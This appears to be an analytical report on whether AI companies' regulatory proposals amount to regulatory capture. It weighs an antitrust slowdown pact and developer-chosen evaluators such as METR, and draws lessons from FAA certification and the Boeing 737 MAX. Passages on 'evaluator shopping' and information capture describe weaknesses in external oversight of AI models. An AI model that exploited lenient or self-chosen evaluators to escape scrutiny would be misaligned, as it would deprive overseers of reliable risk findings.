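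The exemption would not cover a new company that spent more than $1 billion a year on research, even if it had no revenue, and a challenger with that budget may be the most likely to catch up. But if compliance cost $10 million a year, as the earlier example assumed, it would equal less than 1% of the company's research budget.

Delay could be a bigger barrier than paperwork. Sacks's prediction of queues fits OpenAI's plan better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's plan would make developers of the most capable models wait for a government test, but they could release a model without penalty if the testing centre missed a statutory deadline. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would act after finding a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a report of significant catastrophic risk, rather than approve each release. Amodei's June essay suggests a stricter regime, so a bill based on the essay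 could be a bigger barrier than one based on the framework.

OpenAI's deadline creates a different problem, because developers could release their models if the centre's tests ran late. A company could therefore weaken the rule without changing the law, by lobbying Congress to give the centre too little money or too few staff to finish on time.

Open-weight developers have more reason to worry than start-ups do. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act against a model that, even with its safeguards, poses a significant catastrophic risk as deployed. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, it could fail this test where an equally capable closed model would pass. Meta, which has released many open models, would be exposed to such action.

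*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports Sacks's claim in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models. He was objecting to attempts to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. Anthropic wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to the developer Simon Willison. Amodei has also said that the rules should leave room for them.

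OpenAI's blueprint contains a more direct restriction, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The rule would help closed American developers win government contracts if open-weight or foreign developers could not get their systems evaluated. It would do much less harm to competition if the centre tested any model on request.

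Reporting on the companies' lobbying gives some support to the suspicion that they had competitors in mind. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, write that the two rivals lobbied before the White House finished its testing framework to make sure that lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had to comply. That could be an attempt to raise rivals' costs. It could equally be a request for equal treatment, because a framework covering only the two leaders would give everyone behind them an advantage. The lobbying is compatible with Anthropic's proposed exemption, since neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is a small firm.

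### Agreeing to slow down

The companies' gain is easiest to see in the proposed slowdown. Suppose three leading developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid falling behind the others. If all three agree to spend $6 billion, each saves $4 billion without falling behind, while customers wait longer for better models. A company that made the same cut alone would save the same amount but could lose far more in sales.

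Amodei acknowledges part of this benefit when he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Safety advocates see this as the reason to coordinate, since no company wants to slow down alone. An antitrust lawyer would be suspicious of the same arrangement, because agreements among competitors to improve their products more slowly are normally what antitrust law exists to prevent. Whether the arrangement serves the public depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk and on who decides when to speed up again.

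Companies have good reason to think such an agreement is legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have not accepted public safety as a general excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remarks about needing legal cover and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for it. Companies' public support for the same idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a company's promise to act in return for a competitor doing the same.

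How much protection the companies want is less clear. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July is narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes it as an exemption for companies that share information about threats. That would let one company warn another about a new way to misuse its models, but would not cover an agreement on when to release new models. The bill also came two months before Amodei's essay, so it cannot have been a response to the essay. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

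Lawyers disagree about whether safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they clearly benefit the public. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* replies that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Both could be right, because a company that cannot predict how a court will rule may avoid even lawful cooperation. Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies would address that fear without protecting agreements on the pace of development.

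A cap on the rate of progress set by Congress would avoid much of the problem, because companies would not need a private agreement with their competitors. The speed limits in Amodei's November essay could work this way. Companies could still lobby for a cap that suited the leading company, but legislators would have to vote on it in public, and a challenger could ask them to change it.

### METR and the choice of evaluator

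Sacks's charge against METR has two parts, money and people. Erickson's column makes the most detailed case for it, but most of its evidence concerns the funding of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning about AI, and of groups whose leaders spread his announcement. Some of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation or through a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's giving, and both men invested in Anthropic. This shows that some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety advocacy, but it does not establish that they fund METR, let alone influence its findings.

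Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, which is another reason to check it. At least two details are wrong. The column says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it. It also dates Sacks's reply to a Friday, but he was replying to an essay published on a Saturday, and the press had reported his reply by Sunday.

METR has long said that it does not accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. That answers the suggestion that Anthropic pays for METR's verdicts, but not concerns about donors who own Anthropic shares or about friendships in a small field. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did several of Anthropic's founders. Ties like these can produce cultural capture without any payment.

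METR has criticised Anthropic in public. When the company dropped the central pledge of its safety policy in February 2026, METR's Chris Painter warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment that sets off an alarm, according to the website Frontier Voices. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Both cases are evidence that METR does not simply protect the companies. Because METR needs Anthropic's permission to keep its access, a harder test would be a finding that delayed one of Anthropic's releases.

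Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to certify their independence, which may include disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment links. If METR published this information about its staff and main donors, outsiders could check the ties Sacks alleges. But the framework does not make clear whether a donor's shares in a developer would disqualify an evaluator that holds none itself.

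The rules for choosing an evaluator are a more serious weakness than anything known about METR. Under Anthropic's framework the developer engages the evaluator, and Anthropic warns that this could lead to "evaluator shopping", with companies looking for the most lenient one. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, but these are suggestions, while it firmly recommends requiring developers to engage an evaluator. An agency could also reject an evaluator that was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little access.

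One of the framework's optional safeguards against government overreach would make this weakness worse by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and its chosen evaluator both concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not restrict it merely because its own experts disagreed. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want limits on official discretion, since the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models two days after it published the framework. But this limit would write information capture into law. Letting the agency commission a second evaluation and act on the result would give it a check on the first one without giving it unlimited power.

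Embedded evaluators raise the same issue. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. But those supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank does not choose them. An evaluator that Anthropic invites in can still discover much more than it could by reading the company's published reports. It would be more independent if a law guaranteed it access that the company could not end.

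### The interests on each side

The companies' defenders have a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy. A company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it, and the risks it describes are no less real because it might gain from regulation. The Hugging Face attack happened, whatever Amodei's motives for citing it, and led OpenAI to pause some of its own training for two weeks.

The proposals would also bind the companies that made them. Anthropic would have to publish a risk report every six months, give an outsider access to its most capable models and face fines that rise with its worldwide revenue. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is his own account, and a company can accept a burden if it expects its rivals to bear a heavier one. In February its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the weakened safety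 pledge by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that believes this has both safety and commercial reasons to want the same rules for everyone.

Kahn also argues more broadly, against Sacks, that regulated industries can remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they must follow food safety and labour rules. The example shows that regulation need not end competition, but opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, and restaurants do not make agreements with each other about how quickly to improve their food.

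The critics have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor. So is Gavin Baker, whose criticism of Anthropic on the podcast Sacks co-hosts led to the August argument. Investors in start-ups benefit when those companies can build on free models instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Sacks said that the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July that wide access to AI protects the public from control by a few companies and governments. A rule based on that argument would also protect Meta's freedom to release open models.

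OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells closed models but also backs investment in open ones. These interests don't refute the critics' arguments. Sacks's objection to a cartel is consistent with his earlier views. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he was already praising the rivalry between five American developers in August 2025. If the companies' interests don't settle whether their warnings are true, Sacks's investments don't settle whether an agreement between the companies would harm customers.

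Judged by likely effects, the accusation of capture is strongest against a private agreement to slow down with a broad antitrust exemption, and against evaluations in which the developer chooses the evaluator. It is much weaker against testing rules that apply only to the largest developers and leave existing liability in place. A legislator could therefore adopt the tests, refuse the exemption and have an agency assign the evaluator.

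The companies' motives remain uncertain, but their response to a bill like that would help reveal them. If Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, the theory that they wanted protection from competition would be much weaker. If they opposed only the parts that reduced their control, there would be much stronger grounds to suspect capture.

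## What do aviation regulators actually approve?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, the separate designs of its engines, the factory, the individual aircraft, the pilots and the airline before the airliner carries passengers. Amodei's comparison between unsafe models and unsafe aircraft instead brings to mind a single decision to permit or refuse a release.

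| Approval | Who applies | What the FAA checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for an aircraft (Part 25 for large airliners) | Aircraft manufacturer | The design meets the safety standards and has no unsafe feature |
| Type certificate for an engine (Part 33) or propeller (Part 35) | Engine or propeller manufacturer | The design meets its own standards |
| Production certificate | Manufacturer | The factory can make accurate copies of the approved design |
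| Airworthiness certificate | Owner of the aircraft | This particular aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly |
| Pilot certificate | Pilot | Knowledge, skill and experience |
| Air carrier certificate (operating rules in Part 121) | Airline | Management, manuals, training and maintenance |

The "Parts" are chapters of federal aviation regulation. The FAA also certifies repair stations, mechanics and the dispatchers who plan airline flights.

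### One engine, from design to scheduled flight

These approvals can come years apart. The FAA certified the design of the GE9X, which GE Aerospace built for Boeing's 777X, in September 2020. As of early December 2026, the engine has not entered passenger service because the aircraft has no type certificate.

The manufacturer does most of the certification work. Under Part 21 of the eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, it submits drawings, calculations and test reports, and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA can inspect the product and run its own tests before deciding whether it agrees. If the FAA agrees, the applicant is entitled to the certificate. Unlike the old Civil Aeronautics Board, the FAA does not consider whether the market needs another competitor. If a design has a novel feature that the existing standards don't cover, the FAA writes special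 conditions for it.

An engine as large as the GE9X faces some violent tests under Part 33:

- **Endurance:** The standard test lasts 150 hours and repeats a six-hour sequence 25 times, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.
- **Blade failure:** A fan blade breaks off at maximum speed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, the engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mountings.
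- **One large bird:** A 3.65 kg bird hits the most vulnerable part of the fan at 200 knots. The engine may stop, but it must not endanger the aircraft, for example by throwing out heavy debris.
- **A flock:** Four birds of 1.15 kg each enter within about a second. The engine may lose at most a quarter of its thrust, and must then keep running through a 20-minute schedule that resembles a return to the airport.

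The eCFR's *Bird ingestion* sets the bird weights according to the size of the engine's inlet. But in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007), the FAA declined to require tests on fan blades with the kind of damage that occurs in normal service. It applies the engine standards to undamaged products, so airlines and mechanics have to control wear later.

Even after an engine has a type certificate, an aircraft manufacturer must show that the engine is safe on its particular aircraft. The FAA's *14 CFR Parts Applicable to Engines & Propellers* lists installation on large airliners separately, under Part 25. Boeing, for example, has to show that the 777X can supply the engine with fuel, contain a fire and keep flying if one engine fails. FAA engineers and test pilots review this work, although the agency delegates many findings to Boeing employees.

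Flight tests can take a long time. Boeing (2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737-10, which the FAA certified in October. The 777X's engine, the GE9X, has needed more work since it was certified. According to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*, GE's chief financial officer said in September that a durability problem with one of the engine's seals would not delay the aircraft's planned entry into service in 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* nevertheless predicts another delay to the aircraft's certification.

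The FAA next considers whether the manufacturer can build products that perform as the prototype did. For a production certificate, it audits the manufacturer's quality system, as described in the FAA's *Production Certificates*. A company that builds engines under only a type certificate must instead test every engine, including at least five hours at its maximum continuous power, according to the eCFR's *Tests*.

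Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, although Haynes (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, calls the type certificate the final regulatory hurdle before deliveries. This check is usually quick. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* entitles the owner of a new aircraft from an approved factory to a certificate without further proof, though the FAA may inspect the aircraft. The certificate remains valid only while the aircraft is properly maintained.

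The airline and its crew need approval too. An airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, and a 777 captain also needs a rating for that type of aircraft. The airline must show the FAA that its training, maintenance and manuals are adequate. The first US airline to fly a new type must normally complete 100 hours of proving flights. The captain and the airline's dispatcher share responsibility for deciding whether each scheduled flight can depart safely.

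Some approvals depend on the route, so an engine's record may be good enough for one route but not for another. A twin-engine aircraft crossing an ocean may be hours from an airport if one engine stops, so the FAA sets reliability targets for long routes. On routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the target for the worldwide fleet is generally no more than one engine shutdown in 50,000 engine hours. Beyond 180 minutes, it is one in 100,000. The aircraft and engine manufacturers report the shutdown rate to the FAA, normally every month.

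### Stricter proof for worse failures

The FAA requires more evidence about a failure that could destroy the aircraft than about one that would only inconvenience passengers. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures on large airliners by their effects and gives an approximate probability limit for each class.

| Class | Possible effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
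| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

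The regulation states the last limit in words, not numbers. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it ever to happen to any aircraft of that type. It must also not result from any single failure, so a manufacturer can't rely on arguing that one vital part will almost never break. The numbers are guidance, and a calculation that meets them may not be enough evidence by itself.

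According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target of one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each cause an accident, so they divided the target by 100, which allows each failure once in every billion flight hours.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure that is as frequent as the limit allows would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. But if all 100 possible failures were that frequent, the fleet would have nine accidents on average. The system is safe only if most of these failures are much rarer than the limit allows.

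Test flights cannot confirm such a figure, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers have to combine parts tests, service records and an analysis of how several failures could occur together. An error in their assumptions can make the aircraft look far safer than it is.

Software needs a different method because it does not wear out. A programming error is present from the start and in every copy, so adding a second computer with the same program may not help. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to show compliance. The standard sets five levels of assurance based on how severe the effects of a software failure could be. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor ones, has 26, and Level E has none.

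The 777X carries software at both the highest and lowest levels. Its flight control software belongs at Level A because an error in it could make the aircraft uncontrollable. Engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test its logic in detail. For example, if a program raises the wing spoilers only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed them, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

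Software in the passenger entertainment system can normally be Level E, because passengers only lose their entertainment if it crashes. The manufacturer mainly has to show that the system can't interfere with important equipment, start a fire or give someone an electric shock. Canadian investigators concluded that a damaged entertainment-system cable had probably helped start the fire that brought down Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, killing all 229 people on board.

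The level depends on what the software does on the aircraft, so the same program can need different levels for different uses. A moving map for passengers can be Level E. If pilots relied on the same map to avoid mountains, it would need much stronger assurance. The manufacturer proposes the severity class and the FAA reviews it, which gives the manufacturer a reason to argue for a lower one.

This method is also hard to apply to machine learning. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the FAA already has the legal power to regulate AI on board aircraft but needs to update its software process. That process is designed for software with repeatable results and fully traceable requirements, and it does not cover the quality of training data.

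The FAA's requirements also depend on the kind of aircraft. A light-sport aircraft needs no type certificate. Its manufacturer declares that it meets an industry standard, and the FAA inspects the individual aircraft. The FAA approves some other aircraft only for special purposes, such as crop spraying or firefighting.

### After approval

Certification does not find every fault, so manufacturers must keep reporting problems. They have 24 hours to tell the FAA about serious defects, including fires, engine failures and major structural damage. The 24 hours start when the company determines that a reportable defect has occurred, so a slow internal investigation can delay the report. Airlines separately report mechanical trouble. Pilots and other workers can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported promptly.

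If the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design may share, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the affected aircraft. In April 2018 an engine fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines 737. Debris smashed a window, and a passenger died. Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the most heavily used blades of that engine model within 20 days.

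The accident also exposed a gap between the approval of the engine and the approval of the aircraft. The engine's design had passed its blade-failure test, but the broken blade damaged the cowl around the engine, and a piece of the cowl hit the window. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Boeing redesign the cowl, because the engine test had not shown how this part of the aircraft would behave.

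Airlines must also run a safety management system, in which they look for hazards, reduce the risks and check whether their measures work. In 2024, the FAA extended this duty to companies that hold both the type and production certificates for the same product. The system covers how the whole company works, so it can catch problems that a review of one design would miss. But a company can keep complete safety records and still fail to fix a dangerous part.

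The NTSB investigates accidents separately from the FAA, so the agency that approved an aircraft does not judge its own decision. Manufacturers and airlines help investigators establish the facts, because they know the equipment best, but the board writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. The board can recommend a new rule but cannot impose one. For example, the FAA did not adopt its suggestion to test engines with damaged blades.

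Even when the FAA accepts a lesson, it can take years to adopt a rule. In January 2009 geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. In response, the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) added a test of whether an engine can survive a bird entering its core during a climb, 14 years after the accident. The new test still uses a bird much lighter than a Canada goose. It also came too late for the GE9X, because an engine normally has to meet only the rules in force when its manufacturer applies for approval.

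### What needs no approval

The FAA does not license aerodynamics research, so engineers can design a new wing, simulate it, test a model in a wind tunnel and publish the results without the agency's permission. They can also run an experimental engine on a ground stand, although workplace safety, environmental and export laws still apply. The FAA gets involved in ground tests mainly when a manufacturer wants to use the results for certification. The manufacturer must then show that the tested engine matches the design it wants approved.

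Research flights do need permission. In 2018 GE tested the GE9X under the wing of a modified Boeing 747, two years before the FAA certified the engine. The eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* allows experimental certificates for research and development, which normally last three years. Aircraft flying under them may not carry passengers or cargo for hire.

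## When did aviation regulators serve the industry, and what was done about it?

The Civil Aeronautics Board served the American airline industry for four decades by protecting established airlines from competition, until Congress ended the system in 1978. The FAA's record is more mixed. Fatal accidents fell greatly under its oversight, but the agency let Boeing employees make most of the safety findings on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

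### The law the industry wanted

In the early 1920s, American pilots could sell rides without a federal licence or a federal inspection of their aircraft. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, people with commercial interests in flying pushed the government to set safety standards. The FAA writes in a separate account of its origins that the industry's leaders believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

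The 1926 federal aviation safety law is a good example of an industry asking for regulation without capturing it. Airlines and manufacturers wanted people to trust aircraft, and the public wanted flying to be safer. The companies expected to profit mainly from a larger market rather than from shutting out rivals. The standards did push out some travelling stunt pilots, whose cheap surplus military aircraft could not meet them, but this also protected those pilots' passengers. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that the industry made the law worse for the public, which would be hard here because the likely alternative was no federal safety law.

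### The Civil Aeronautics Board

In 1938 Congress also began requiring airlines to get federal permission to open a route, leave one or change a fare. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided these requests. The Depression had made legislators suspicious of competition, and the airlines' trade association had lobbied for protection from it.

The 16 airlines that already flew scheduled services received permanent rights to their routes and became known as the trunk airlines. The Board refused nearly a hundred applications from new carriers over the following decades and never admitted another trunk airline. It did license smaller local airlines, mostly for routes with little traffic. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between New York and California at low fares. The Board left the application undecided for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence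 was out of date.

The Board could regulate only interstate flights. California and Texas had much lighter rules for airlines that flew only within the state, so economists could compare the two systems. The fares below, from the mid-1970s, come from an inquiry by Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee.

| Route | Distance (miles) | Controlled by the Board? | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | No | $18.75 |
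| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | Yes | $38.89 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | No | $13.89 on evenings and weekends, $23.15 otherwise |
| Los Angeles–Las Vegas | 236 | Yes | $28.70 |

The Board's defenders replied that flying was cheaper in California because of its good weather and unusually busy routes. Weather may explain part of the gap with Chicago, but Las Vegas also has good weather. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, wrote that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they could have without it. A 1972 study by the economist Theodore Keeler also estimated that unregulated fares would have been lower. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed Keeler's study in its 1977 report *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* and agreed that airlines could cut their costs per passenger and that fares could then fall.

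The airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed with more frequent flights, emptier aircraft and, on some jumbo jets, piano bars. Much of the extra money passengers paid went into these costs and into wages, so high fares did not make the airlines especially rich. Protection from new competitors was still valuable to the trunk airlines, and most of them fought to keep it.

Whether this was capture depends on how one defines the public interest. If capture means moving policy away from what the legislature intended, much of the Board's conduct doesn't qualify, because Congress had meant to shelter the airlines. Keller's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation* describes the original goal as creating conditions for commercial aviation to grow. The 1938 law is a better candidate for capture, since the airlines lobbied for it. So is an unannounced freeze in the early 1970s, when the Board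 stopped hearing most applications for new routes even though no statute required it to.

Stigler's theory suggests such a system should last, because no passenger loses much on one trip. But Kennedy's 1975 hearings, held at a time of high inflation, gave voters a comparison they could understand. His subcommittee concluded that the law came from a period when "competition was looked upon with suspicion and disfavor" and no longer served the public (Library of Congress, 2022).

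The Board's leaders then helped to dismantle it. John Robson, who became chairman in 1975, proposed an experiment in which airlines could start or end services freely. The Board began to let charter airlines compete with the regulated carriers and allowed American Airlines to discount some fares by up to 45%. The economist Alfred Kahn, who took over in 1977, went further and campaigned for Congress to end the controls. The airlines also stopped opposing deregulation as a group when United, the largest of them, supported it.

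President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. It phased out limits on entry, routes and fares but left federal safety rules in place. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985. The Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, judges that passengers have generally benefited from lower fares and more service.

### The FAA's double duty

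The 1926 act also required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce, so one official had to both promote the industry and police it. Congress gave the FAA a similar pair of duties when it created the agency in 1958. The two duties conflict whenever a safety measure costs airlines money.

In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression for holds of this kind after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had declined to require them because of the cost to airlines. The NTSB named that decision as one of the causes of the crash.

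In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty to promote air commerce, though the agency must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The new wording could not change the incentives of officials who heard from manufacturers every day but rarely from passengers. In a draft survey from February 2020, many FAA safety staff still thought their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

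### Delegation

The FAA has always relied on people outside the agency for some certification work. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, to make findings on its behalf. In 2005 it created a broader system called Organization Designation Authorization, which puts a unit inside the company in charge of this work. Boeing's unit selected and managed the employees who represented the FAA, and the agency had much less say than before in who was chosen.

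The FAA meant to delegate routine and low-risk findings and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

Industry helped bring this about. In 2012 a committee co-chaired by the FAA manager Ali Bahrami and a Boeing official who advised on delegation recommended improvements to certification, and the FAA responded by expanding delegation. Bahrami later worked for the aerospace manufacturers' trade association, then returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. His career doesn't prove that he favoured industry, but moving between regulator and industry in this way can produce cultural capture.

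In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned the agency against assuming that a company with large financial incentives would always judge its own designs correctly. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX a month later.

### How MCAS passed certification

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided it didn't have time to design a new aircraft to compete. Instead it created the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column felt slack where the rules require steadily increasing resistance.

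Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A small sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the angle was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

MCAS was dangerous because a single faulty sensor could set it off and because it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far in one activation, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

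The most detailed account of what the regulator missed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Committee staff examined an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. They found several important gaps in what the FAA knew:

- **The slow reaction.** In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.
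- **The larger role.** Hours after approving the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
- **The doubts inside Boeing.** One of the company's FAA representatives asked in 2015 whether a single bad sensor could affect MCAS. Another concern about bad sensor readings followed a test flight in 2016. Neither reached the FAA.
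- **The missing alert.** A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about the system by name and described it as new. But the minutes of a 2013 meeting show employees worrying that if they stressed that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

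Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to pay the airline at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

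The FAA meanwhile delegated more of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing, from 28 of 87 (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

### The crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The same thing had happened on the aircraft a day earlier, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they had landed safely. The next crew didn't know about this, and their manual did not explain MCAS.

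The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive nine days after the crash, but it did not name MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

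### Was the FAA captured?

In a report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed the 737 MAX accidents on Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight", which they attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

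In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) agreed with much of the criticism, though it did not use the word "capture". It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's system did not give enough independence to the employees who acted for the FAA.

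Some of this was deception rather than capture, since an agency can believe a false statement without wanting to help the company that made it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year. But the FAA was easy to mislead because it depended on Boeing for its facts, which is called information capture.

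Some evidence also suggests that it affected the outcome. An international panel of aviation authorities, whose findings the House committee quotes, believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate review of how it used the stabiliser. The panel thought this review would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose.

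The best evidence that the FAA also knowingly favoured Boeing comes from safety problems that did not cause the two crashes. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In the FAA's draft survey, 56% of the staff in its aircraft certification service said that outside influence was too strong and was affecting safety. These are opinions, but the staff were well placed to see such pressure.

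The evidence for information capture is strong. Deliberate corrosive capture is less well supported but plausible, since Boeing and other manufacturers had sought more delegation and the FAA granted it faster than it built up its ability to supervise. This does not prove that the agency approved MCAS as a favour to Boeing.

### What Congress changed

The House investigation led to a bipartisan law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the conditions:

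- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
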